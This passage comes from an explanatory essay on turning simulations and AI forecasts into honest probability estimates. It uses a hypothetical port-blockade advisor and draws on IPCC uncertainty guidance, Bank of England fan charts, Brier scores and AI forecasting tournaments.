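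They describe two ways to judge how far a model could be wrong, depending on whether the task is "weather-like" or "climate-like". In weather-like tasks, the forecaster makes many predictions, compares them with what happened and learns how far to trust the model. Climate-like tasks offer few or no chances to check, so experts have to judge how the model relates to reality and state its known limits. Their example is a judgement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Climate models gave a central 90 per cent range for the global temperature in 2100, but the IPCC judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. Some of the scientists who made this judgement had worked on the models.

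A port blockade is a climate-like task because comparable cases are so few, even though the answer will arrive within 180 days. So the advisor needs people who know the neighbour to say how the simulation is likely to be wrong, and in which direction. Their judgement can also be wrong. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the IPCC's guidance for its 2007 report warned authors that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. But leaving the count unadjusted is also a judgement, and a much less plausible one.

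### Ten language models are not ten witnesses

Simulations with language-model players have their own structural problems, including sensitivity to wording. In the Taiwan Strait game that Lamparth and colleagues gave to experts and models, the briefing listed three presidential priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. The researchers also ran the models without that list. Including it made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It made GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire, and GPT-4o less likely to choose one. A model's aggressiveness and the number of actions it chose also depended on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the team before answering.

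Lamparth and colleagues also found that results depended on which model played. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire and to let the AI-enabled weapon operate fully automatically, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to use it for targeting. The weapon crew's training affected GPT-3.5's decisions but not those of the other models or the humans. An analyst who had used only GPT-3.5 could have wrongly reported that crew training affects how such a crisis unfolds.

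Those models are long out of date, and an advisor shouldn't assume that current ones lean the same way. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline in Payne's tournament, which suggests that the sensitivity remains, even though the deadlines were not the only difference between those games. The advisor can learn how sensitive the port simulation is only by rewording its prompts and swapping its models, as it did in the table.

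Running ten models from ten developers does not give an advisor ten independent forecasts, because the models learned from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. If nine of them produce a blockade most of the time, they may all be making the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options to choose from, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

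A standard formula shows how much this can cost. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With *ρ* at 0.2, ten models are worth 3.6 independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and a hundred models would still be worth slightly less than two. The leaderboard figure is a rate of agreement on test questions, so it can't simply stand in for *ρ*, and the right value for crisis simulations is anyone's guess. It is very unlikely to be zero.

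Disagreement between models is more informative to the advisor than agreement. If two models differ by 19 points, at least one is wrong about the neighbour, whereas ten models may agree because they all drew on the same warlike speeches. A source with different faults, such as a historian of past blockades or a retired officer who has dealt with the neighbour's navy, would be a better check than an eleventh model.

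### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

An advisor who takes these possible errors seriously may be tempted to give the minister a few scenarios and no number. Climate researchers have argued over whether to do this. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions, based on storylines about how societies might develop, and refused to say which were more likely.

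The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that people who use the IPCC's emissions scenarios need probabilities and will supply their own if the experts don't. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall has to weigh the scenarios somehow, and probably knows less about emissions than the people who wrote them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that such numbers would have no basis. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the scenario developers thought probabilities would mislead because technology and society are intrinsically uncertain and because people react to forecasts and so change what happens.

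The port case shows why Schneider was worried. Suppose the minister gets three scenarios without probabilities (no interference, partial inspections and a full blockade). A minister who treats them as equally likely will see a two-thirds chance of trouble, only because the advisor split trouble into two scenarios. A minister could also assume that partial inspections are the central case because they are listed in the middle. Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, repeats in the speech *Central reservations* a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member, that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate because people tend to make this assumption.

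Grübler and Nakicenovic have the better case for emissions in 2100, because nobody can check such a forecast in time to learn from it and the outcome depends on policies that the scenarios are meant to inform. Their objection to assigning probabilities is much weaker for forecasts over 180 days. Human and AI forecasters routinely assign probabilities to political questions over that period, and we can soon check their calibration against what happened. These probabilities can therefore have a basis, but a tally of simulated crises doesn't provide one.

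Reflexivity remains a problem even over a few months, since the neighbour may reconsider if it sees the port preparing. The advisor can allow for this by giving separate probabilities for a blockade with and without open preparations. It makes sense to assign probabilities to the event, a blockade within 180 days. The individual storylines don't need them, because they are included to show the minister how a blockade might happen.

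### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Another way to use an unreliable model is to start from the plan and leave the forecast until later. Practitioners call this decision making under deep uncertainty. The IPCC defines deep uncertainty as when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: which model describes the system, which probabilities to give its key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. For the port simulation, the first two are unknown or disputed.

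Advisers usually settle on a best forecast and then find the best plan for it, an approach critics call "predict-then-act". This gives them a reason to sound surer than they are, because the plan depends on the forecast. Analysts who study deep uncertainty start by stating the plan and what would count as failure. They then run the plan through a wide range of plausible futures and look for the few conditions that separate success from failure. The decision maker can then ask whether those conditions are plausible and whether a cheap change to the plan would remove the weakness.

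A coastal defence plan, for example, might fail once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. Planners can work out how soon that could happen and how long a higher wall would take to build, even if they disagree about how likely the rise is. In a variant called Robust Decision Making, algorithms search large databases of simulation runs for the few inputs that best predict failure. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used it to look for weak points in the management of the Colorado River.

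The port advisor's 16,000 runs are already such a database. Suppose the 30 million would pay for stocks of fuel and medicine and for berths at a smaller port along the coast. The advisor could look for what the runs in which supplies ran short despite these preparations have in common. If the neighbour's patrols reached the smaller port within a week in nearly all of them, the minister would know the plan's weak point, which is useful whether a blockade follows in 18 or 81 per cent of runs.

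The method can't test a plan against an event that nobody put into the model. A plan that survives every imaginable future may cost too much, and then someone has to decide which failures are too unlikely to be worth paying to prevent. Practitioners who use probabilities generally introduce them at that stage, when the decision maker is ready to choose. Whether a range of probabilities is too wide depends on the decision. A range of 0 to 5 per cent is narrow enough for flood managers if they would act the same way throughout it, but too wide if they would act quite differently at 1 per cent than at 5.

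The IPCC came to these methods gradually, after more ambitious ones failed. In its first report, in 1990, it expected research to reduce the uncertainties. In its second, in 1995, it acknowledged that the climate might change in unexpected ways, and tried to weigh the global costs and benefits of cutting emissions. That attempt broke down in disputes over how to discount future damage and how to value a life in rich and poor countries. By 2001 the panel was looking for the best near-term course given the uncertainty, rather than the best course for a century. It added "deep uncertainty" to its glossary only in the sixth round of reports.

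The port advisor could copy how those reports present sea level. They give a likely range based on processes that scientists understand fairly well. They also give higher projections that include the rapid collapse of ice sheets, about which confidence is low, and they assign no probability to these projections. A planner can design for the likely range and then check whether the design would survive the higher projections.

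Specialists in these methods, including researchers at RAND and the Dutch institute Deltares, wrote the history used here, so its favourable view of the methods is unsurprising. They do acknowledge that the IPCC still chooses its main scenarios largely by judgement and starts the analysis with them, whereas Robust Decision Making would produce them at the end.

### The Bank of England and its fan charts

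The Bank of England has tried both probabilities and scenarios in public. From 1996 it published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, in which shaded bands spread out from a central path to show how likely various outcomes are. In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, completed a review of the Bank's forecasting and advised it to drop the charts. Aikman and Barwell reprint his recommendation in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' responses. He argued that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", conveyed little that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly, and received little attention from the public. He wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios alongside its central forecast to help people better understand the reasons for its decisions.

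Thompson and Smith had already used the Bank's charts as an example of economists presenting a fan as the probabilities themselves, where climate scientists would adjust it first. That criticism seems only half right. In an essay for the collection, Aikman points out that the Bank based its fans on its past forecast errors and the committee's judgement, not on runs of its economic model. Past errors measure the gap between forecasts and reality, so they capture faults in the model's structure as well as in its inputs. Such a fan is much closer to Thompson and Smith's way out for weather-like problems than a spread of simulation runs would be. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and the economic growth fans less so.

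Several contributors were reluctant to see the charts dropped. Aikman's sharpest objection was about accountability. Over a long enough period, anyone can check whether inflation landed inside the bands as often as the Bank had indicated, but it is not at all clear how to score a scenario. Goodhart thought the choice of scenarios was even more ad hoc than the fan chart. Kate Barker, an independent economist, accepted that the charts had probably outlived their usefulness, but expected scenarios to be harder to adapt to show uncertainty about how a known shock would affect the economy.

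The Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but it still publishes fan charts. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the charts would continue "for now", with their width set by past forecast errors. The committee would stop tilting the fan to show the balance of risks and describe it in words instead. A month later, the governor, Bailey (2025), presented a new format in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, with detailed scenarios beside the central projection.

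After war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had asked. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained three scenarios, A, B and C, and no central forecast. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 per cent in A and B, and at more than 6 per cent in C.

Taylor welcomed scenarios as a complement to a central forecast but doubted that they could replace one. Taylor argued that the uncertainty remains even if the Bank stops charting it ("the fan is still there"), and that if the Bank gives no central view, markets and commentators will supply their own. Schneider makes a similar argument. Taylor also revealed that the energy prices Bank staff chose for scenario C were at roughly the 95th percentile of outcomes implied by options prices. Anyone who gave the three scenarios equal weight would therefore have greatly overestimated the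 probability of C. Taylor suggested that the Bank could publish guidance on probabilities along with its scenarios.

The three scenarios also changed two assumptions at once, a flaw the port advisor avoided by changing one at a time. From A to C, energy prices and their knock-on effects on wages and other prices both became more severe, so readers could not tell how much of the difference came from each. Taylor filled in the six missing combinations and found that energy prices explained most of the difference in the first year, while the knock-on effects mattered more in the second and third.

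The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November puts inflation at the end of 2027 at 4.0 per cent in its central projection, 5.5 per cent in a scenario with higher energy prices and 3.6 per cent in one with weaker demand. It also includes fan charts, and the Bank expects outcomes to fall inside the fan on 90 occasions out of 100. The Bank sets the fan's width from its forecast errors since 2004 but leaves out those from the pandemic, because that period was exceptional. The 90 per cent therefore holds only if nothing comparably exceptional happens, so even a fan based on a real track record can leave out the Big Surprise. The Bank at least discloses the exclusion in a note to the chart.

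The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) also shows how to tell bad inputs from a bad model after the event. Bank staff went back to the models behind the August 2021 forecast, which had badly underestimated inflation in late 2022, and fed in what had actually happened to energy prices, interest rates and other inputs. Much of the error disappeared. The port advisor could do the same after the 180 days by rerunning the simulation with the real opening event and the real decision on escorts. One such test would prove little. The Bank has decades of forecasts to learn from, while the port advisor has no comparable archive for blockades, though it may well have one for other political questions.

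## Check the advisor's forecasting record and correct the estimate

The port advisor can put the minister's question directly to AI forecasters. The same systems answer hundreds of other questions whose outcomes soon become known. The advisor can use their record on those questions to check how accurate they are and whether their forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and then correct their forecast for the minister.

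### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then over *N* forecasts

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

A forecast of 20 per cent scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

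Good Judgment sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with those of the betting market Polymarket. On the day before the election, the superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, especially since a national swing can move many of them together.

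Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, since anyone who sticks to questions with obvious answers will score close to zero. The score also combines two abilities that an advisor needs to assess separately. For example, three analysts might forecast whether each of ten pay disputes at the port will end in a strike. Strikes follow one of the five calm disputes and three of the five bitter ones.

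| Analyst | Forecast for each calm dispute | Forecast for each bitter dispute | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Averager | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Alarmist | 40% | 80% | 0.24 |

The specialist's probabilities match the frequencies exactly. So do the averager's, because four of the ten disputes ended in a strike, but the averager can't tell a calm dispute from a bitter one. The alarmist can, and is 20 points too high every time. Statisticians separate the two abilities like this:

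Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of events that happened, 0.4, so the last term is 0.24 for everyone. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination, which textbooks call resolution, is the average squared gap between that frequency and *b*. It is 0.04 for the specialist and the alarmist, and zero for the averager. The alarmist's calibration error is also 0.04, which cancels the benefit of discrimination.

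The averager and the alarmist have the same score, but the alarmist is far more useful. Anyone who has seen the alarmist's record can subtract 20 points from each forecast and recover the specialist's forecasts, but no adjustment can recover them from the averager's. A leader should therefore ask for both parts of the score.

### How good AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the contest's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI came first, ahead of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested whether each system was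 as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. P-values that high mean the data don't establish a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, where a program can extrapolate from past values. The other half come from forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on the platform questions, which no earlier system had done.

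The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

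Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between people and bots, reported less favorable results for bots in a synthesis of its research up to May 2026. A team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The margin ranged from 9 to 20 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie, and only one of the four wins was small enough to plausibly be due to chance.

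Much of the disagreement arises because those tournaments ended a year before the ForecastBench announcement. Metaculus also recruits professionals every season and pools the forecasts of about ten of them, which makes its human baseline harder to beat than ForecastBench's two-year-old median. Metaculus staff write the questions by hand, and some require a number or a choice among several options, whereas ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions and generates half of them from templates.

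In newer seasons, bots have nearly closed the gap with professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found the professionals ahead by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which is no evidence of a lead. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He retracts that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written when bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with a company that builds such bots, but the tournament results also support his new view. On public questions that resolve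 within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

### What the systems add to a market price

For each platform question, ForecastBench lets entrants see the market's price or the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined whether entrants improved on that information. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. After Dominus accounted for the chance that some of the 527 would beat the market by luck, none demonstrably beat it, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. Three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the price they were shown.

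ForecastBench also tests its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where always forecasting 50 per cent earns 50, these models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Specialised systems that search the news would presumably lose less without the price. Nobody runs a betting market on the port, so an advisor that reports a good record should say how much of it comes from questions where it could see a market price.

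A forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the market consensus on heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better forecasts than the market alone. The system's forecasts must have reflected something that the traders had missed.

Betting profits are a poorer guide to forecasting skill than Brier scores. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander recounts meeting a forecasting company founder who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention their results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four AI agents on all 104 matches. They picked the same favourite 92 per cent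 of the time and none beat the betting market's Brier score, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent.

### Start from the base rate

The port advisor first finds 40 past crises that had reached about the same stage as today's dispute, including those that later subsided, and checks whether each led to a blockade within the next 180 days. Six did, so the base rate is 15 per cent.

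That figure is uncertain because it rests on only 40 cases. A standard 95 per cent interval for 6 out of 40 runs from 7 to 29 per cent. That range assumes the 40 crises are a random sample, but somebody selected them. Historians write more about crises that ended in blockades, so a careless list will make blockades look more common than they were. A stricter definition of "comparable" would leave cases more similar to the port's situation, but fewer of them. If the advisor kept only the 12 most similar crises and 3 of those had led to a blockade, the interval would run from 9 to 53 per cent.

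In a survey of bot makers that Metaculus ran after its autumn 2025 tournament, 40 per cent of the top 15 prize winners said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 per cent of the lower-ranked half. This doesn't prove that calculating base rates improved their results, since careful bot makers probably do other things well too.

### Pool several forecasts

The advisor now gives the base rate and the evidence on the dispute to five AI forecasters from different developers. It includes the expert-checked routes to a blockade but leaves out the count of 620, which the forecasters might mistake for a probability. Working separately, the five put the likelihood at 18, 22, 25, 30 and 35 per cent.

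The news given to a model can make its forecasts worse. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked models from 2025 whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June. One model correctly answered no, but switched to yes when given headlines that called such a rise likely. The neighbour's threats to close the strait could have the same effect, so the advisor should label threats and rumours in the file.

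To combine the five forecasts, the advisor converts each probability *p* into *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It averages the log-odds and converts the average, *x*, back to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

| Step | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 18% | −1.52 |
| Forecast 2 | 22% | −1.27 |
| Forecast 3 | 25% | −1.10 |
| Forecast 4 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Forecast 5 | 35% | −0.62 |
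| Average of the five | 26% | −1.07 |
| After subtracting 0.3 for past errors | 20% | −1.37 |

In this case a plain average would also have given 26 per cent, and the median, which Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions, is 25. The method matters more when a forecast is extreme. Forecasts of 1 and 50 per cent have a plain average of about 26 per cent, but averaging their log-odds gives 9 per cent, because log-odds depend on ratios and going from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds. An advisor should choose its method before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise it may choose the one that gives the answer it prefers.

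Pooling forecasts helps up to a point. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. By summer the top ten bots were 0.26 points behind, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 was 12.08 behind. A handful of forecasters with good records is therefore enough. Language models also make correlated errors, which limits how much a sixth or seventh could add.

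### Recalibrate on past results

Pooling leaves in place any error that all five forecasters share, such as taking threats too seriously. The advisor can correct for this with its own record, as anyone could with the alarmist's. The usual method, called Platt scaling, adjusts the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

The number *a* moves every forecast up or down. The number *b* moves forecasts away from 50 per cent if it is above 1, which suits a forecaster who hedges too much, and towards 50 per cent if it is below 1. (This *b* is not the share of events in the Brier formula.) The advisor chooses the values of *a* and *b* that would have best fitted its past forecasts, then ideally checks them on forecasts it didn't use for the fitting.

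When Metaculus applied this to bots' forecasts from two tournaments, Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. ForecastBench measured the progress of leading models at about 0.016 a year in late 2025, so on yes-or-no questions a simple formula improved scores by roughly as much as a year of model progress. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions.

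The port advisor's pooled forecasts on earlier political questions have been too high. Events it put at 50 per cent happened about 43 per cent of the time, and events it put at 70 per cent happened about 63 per cent of the time. An *a* of −0.3 with a *b* of 1 fits that pattern and lowers the blockade estimate from 26 to 20 per cent.

The correction has its own margin of error. Even with 400 past forecasts of around 20 per cent, the advisor could estimate *a* only to within about 0.25 either way, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 17 to 25 per cent. The advisor also has to avoid correcting the same fault twice. Some systems, including the one in *AIA Forecaster*, already recalibrate their output. The advisor should therefore calculate the shift from the record of the final pooled forecasts, after any adjustment by the developers.

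### Cap the extremes

Some bot makers also cap their system's forecasts, for example at 2 and 98 per cent. Metaculus found that, among prize winners in the autumn 2025 survey, capping correlated more strongly with higher scores than any other practice did (0.48). The likely reason is that bots sometimes misread a question or rely on old news. One such mistake at 99.9 per cent can wipe out a season's gains, while a correct forecast at 99.9 scores hardly better than one at 98.

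None of the five port forecasts is near a limit, so capping does not change them. But capping can do harm when the forecast is for a rare disaster. With a floor of 2 per cent, an advisor would report an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance at twenty times its real probability, and a government might spend heavily on it. In such cases, a better safeguard is to have a person check that the system has understood the question.

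### How far new evidence could move the estimate

A likelihood of 20 per cent means odds of one to four. The advisor considers what it might learn before the minister has to decide, and how much each piece of news would change those odds. A firm promise of naval escorts from an ally could cut the odds by more than half, while news that the neighbour had called up reserve crews for its patrol ships could more than double them.

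The advisor judges that the strongest news it can plausibly expect would multiply or divide the odds by about 2.2, so further evidence might plausibly move the estimate as low as 10 per cent or as high as 35. This range is a judgement about future news, not a 95 per cent interval, and it is unrelated to the range of 18 to 81 per cent that came from changing the simulation's assumptions.

### How far a record on short questions carries over

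The advisor derived its correction from political questions that mostly resolved within weeks, so the correction may not suit the naval blockade it is now being applied to. The tournaments have the same limitation. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

The most encouraging evidence comes from human forecasts. A team at Tel Aviv University examined about a million forecasts from four platforms, over periods from hours to years. Its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, found the probabilities well calibrated overall, even early on, when information was scarce. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the published version, which also reports systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. According to Blizovsky's Hebrew article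 *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (2026), the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflict and international relations and too low for elections. So the port advisor is probably right to lower its estimate, but a study of human forecasts can't confirm that 0.3 is the right amount for an AI system.

A good forecasting record in one field doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated the progress most, along with the general public. Alexander mentions that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. That miss alone would prove little, since 5 per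 cent events do happen, but Todd describes a run of misses in the same direction.

It is less clear whether AI is especially weak at geopolitics. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a survey in which many forecasters thought that AI does well where data is plentiful and struggles with geopolitical judgement, where data is sparse. In Karkar and Chopra's test, however, GPT-5 did better on geopolitics than on sport, with Brier scores of 0.14 and 0.28. Each category had only 25 questions, so the gap could partly be luck. The geopolitical questions may also have been easier, because most threatened wars and proposed treaties don't happen in any given month, and a forecaster who always expects the status quo will score well without being able to tell which ones will. ForecastBench has a similar problem, since Dominus found that the market forecast for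 half of its platform questions was already within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent.

The minister's second question, whether open preparations would make a blockade less likely, resembles the questions in the advisor's record even less. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so a good score on ordinary questions shouldn't reassure the minister about the answer to this one. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy computer game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

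The advisor also cannot simply wait for a record on strategic events, because 20 comparable crises might take decades and 20 results could still easily fail to expose a forecasting error. If the advisor made 20 separate forecasts of 20 per cent, it should expect four of the events to happen, but anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. If such events really happened 35 per cent of the time, the average would be seven, which is within that range.

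In the meantime the advisor can check whether its correction holds across different kinds of questions. It can calculate the shift separately for questions that resolved in a week and in five months, for military and domestic subjects, and for questions with and without a market price. If the shift stays near 0.3 in every group, applying it to a 180-day question about a blockade requires only modest extrapolation, but applying it to a ten-year forecast would still require a lot. A gap will remain because some of the ministry's evidence is secret, and Metaculus found no study that had tested AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions with its internal documents.

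### What to disclose when no relevant record exists

A forecasting record applies only to the set-up that produced it, so an advisor that has just switched to a new language model may have none. Developers often use a backtest instead, in which the model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Backtests tend to overstate the model's skill, because the outcome may be in its training data or turn up in a search. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study in which models told to act as if they lacked the information scored very differently from models that actually lacked it. It also describes a claim of superhuman forecasting, based on 177 backtested questions, that did not hold up on a different set of questions. An advisor can report a backtest, but should label it as one and give it much less weight than a live record.

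If the port advisor had no live record, it would have no grounds for subtracting 0.3. It should report the pooled 26 per cent as uncorrected, beside the base rate of 15 per cent, and explain the forecasters' evidence for going above the base rate. A correction based only on the claim that AI forecasts "usually" run high would also be falsely precise.

The port advisor is in between, with a record on political questions and none on blockades. It could tell the minister:

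"This system has never forecast a blockade. Six of 40 comparable crises led to a blockade. Five AI forecasts, made without a market price, gave a pooled estimate of 26 per cent. We lowered that to 20 per cent because the system's forecasts on short political questions have been too high, but nobody has tested that correction on naval crises."

The note takes less than half a minute to read. A minister who doubts that the advisor's record on elections and summits is a good guide to its naval forecasts can undo the correction and return to the original estimate of 26.

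## Say how well founded the estimate is, separately from how likely the event is

The port advisor's estimate is 20 per cent, but the minister can't tell from that number alone how solid it is. For example, the chance that a fair coin will land heads is 50 per cent. An analyst who knows almost nothing about two countries, and sees no reason to lean either way, might also say 50 per cent when asked whether they will settle a border dispute this year.

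A week of research before the toss would not change the analyst's estimate for the coin, but reading the diplomatic cables for an afternoon might move the estimate for the border dispute to 20 or 80 per cent. A leader with a week to spare should therefore use it to look into the dispute.

The advisor therefore has to report its confidence in the estimate as well as the likelihood of the event. Even experts in climate science and intelligence analysis have found it hard to keep the two separate.

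### How the IPCC rates its findings

The IPCC has used common rules for this since 2000. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the current version, which works roughly like this:

1. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way.
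2. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but there is no fixed formula. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report just those two ratings.
4. They state a likelihood if the evidence supports a probability and their confidence is high or very high. They can then leave the confidence unstated.

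Each finding also needs a *traceable account*, which describes the evidence and explains how the authors judged it. The likelihood terms have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
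| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Optional extra terms.

The ranges overlap, so an event that the IPCC calls "likely" could have a probability of 70 or 99 per cent. Authors who can give a narrower numerical range should use that instead. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because that would treat the border dispute like the coin.

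IPCC reports rate findings in different ways. They state some as plain facts, such as the 2021 conclusion that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Others have only a likelihood, with high confidence implied, such as the finding that Arctic sea ice "very likely" shrank in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. Some have both, such as the finding that the Atlantic's main system of currents is very unlikely to collapse this century, which the IPCC has stated with high confidence. For some glacier projections, the authors had numbers to analyse but reported only "medium confidence" because the models were fairly simple. In the 2007 assessment, the working group on cutting emissions rated only evidence and agreement, without giving confidence or likelihood.

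When one finding depends on another, authors should rate their confidence in each separately. In the port example, the advisor might have medium confidence about what the neighbour would do in a crisis but very low confidence about whether a crisis will start.

### How the scheme has worked

O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022) traces the scheme's history. In the IPCC's first assessment, only the physical scientists used uncertainty language. Stephen Schneider, who wanted probabilities for the emissions scenarios, co-wrote the first common guidance in 2000. Each working group could still choose its own approach for the 2007 report. An outside review in 2010 recommended that all three groups rate evidence and agreement, and the fifth and sixth assessments used the guidance that followed.

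The older rules help explain why people confuse the scales. In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so confidence was a kind of probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped that definition but kept the words.

Use of the scheme is still uneven. Physical scientists state likelihoods more often than other authors, partly because their models produce numbers. In the summaries for policymakers of three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence terms made up between 79 and 98.5 per cent of uncertainty terms. The summaries left out almost all the ratings of evidence and agreement that were common in the chapters, and almost all findings with low confidence. One author said in an interview that governments could rightly ask why scientists were telling them about findings that the scientists themselves had low confidence in.

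Authors also disagree about what the scales measure. Some treat "very confident" and "very likely" as much the same. Others use likelihood for what a particular model or dataset produced, and confidence for whether to believe it. Under the second usage, the port advisor could report the simulation's count as "62 per cent, low confidence", but a minister would still take 62 per cent as the estimate.

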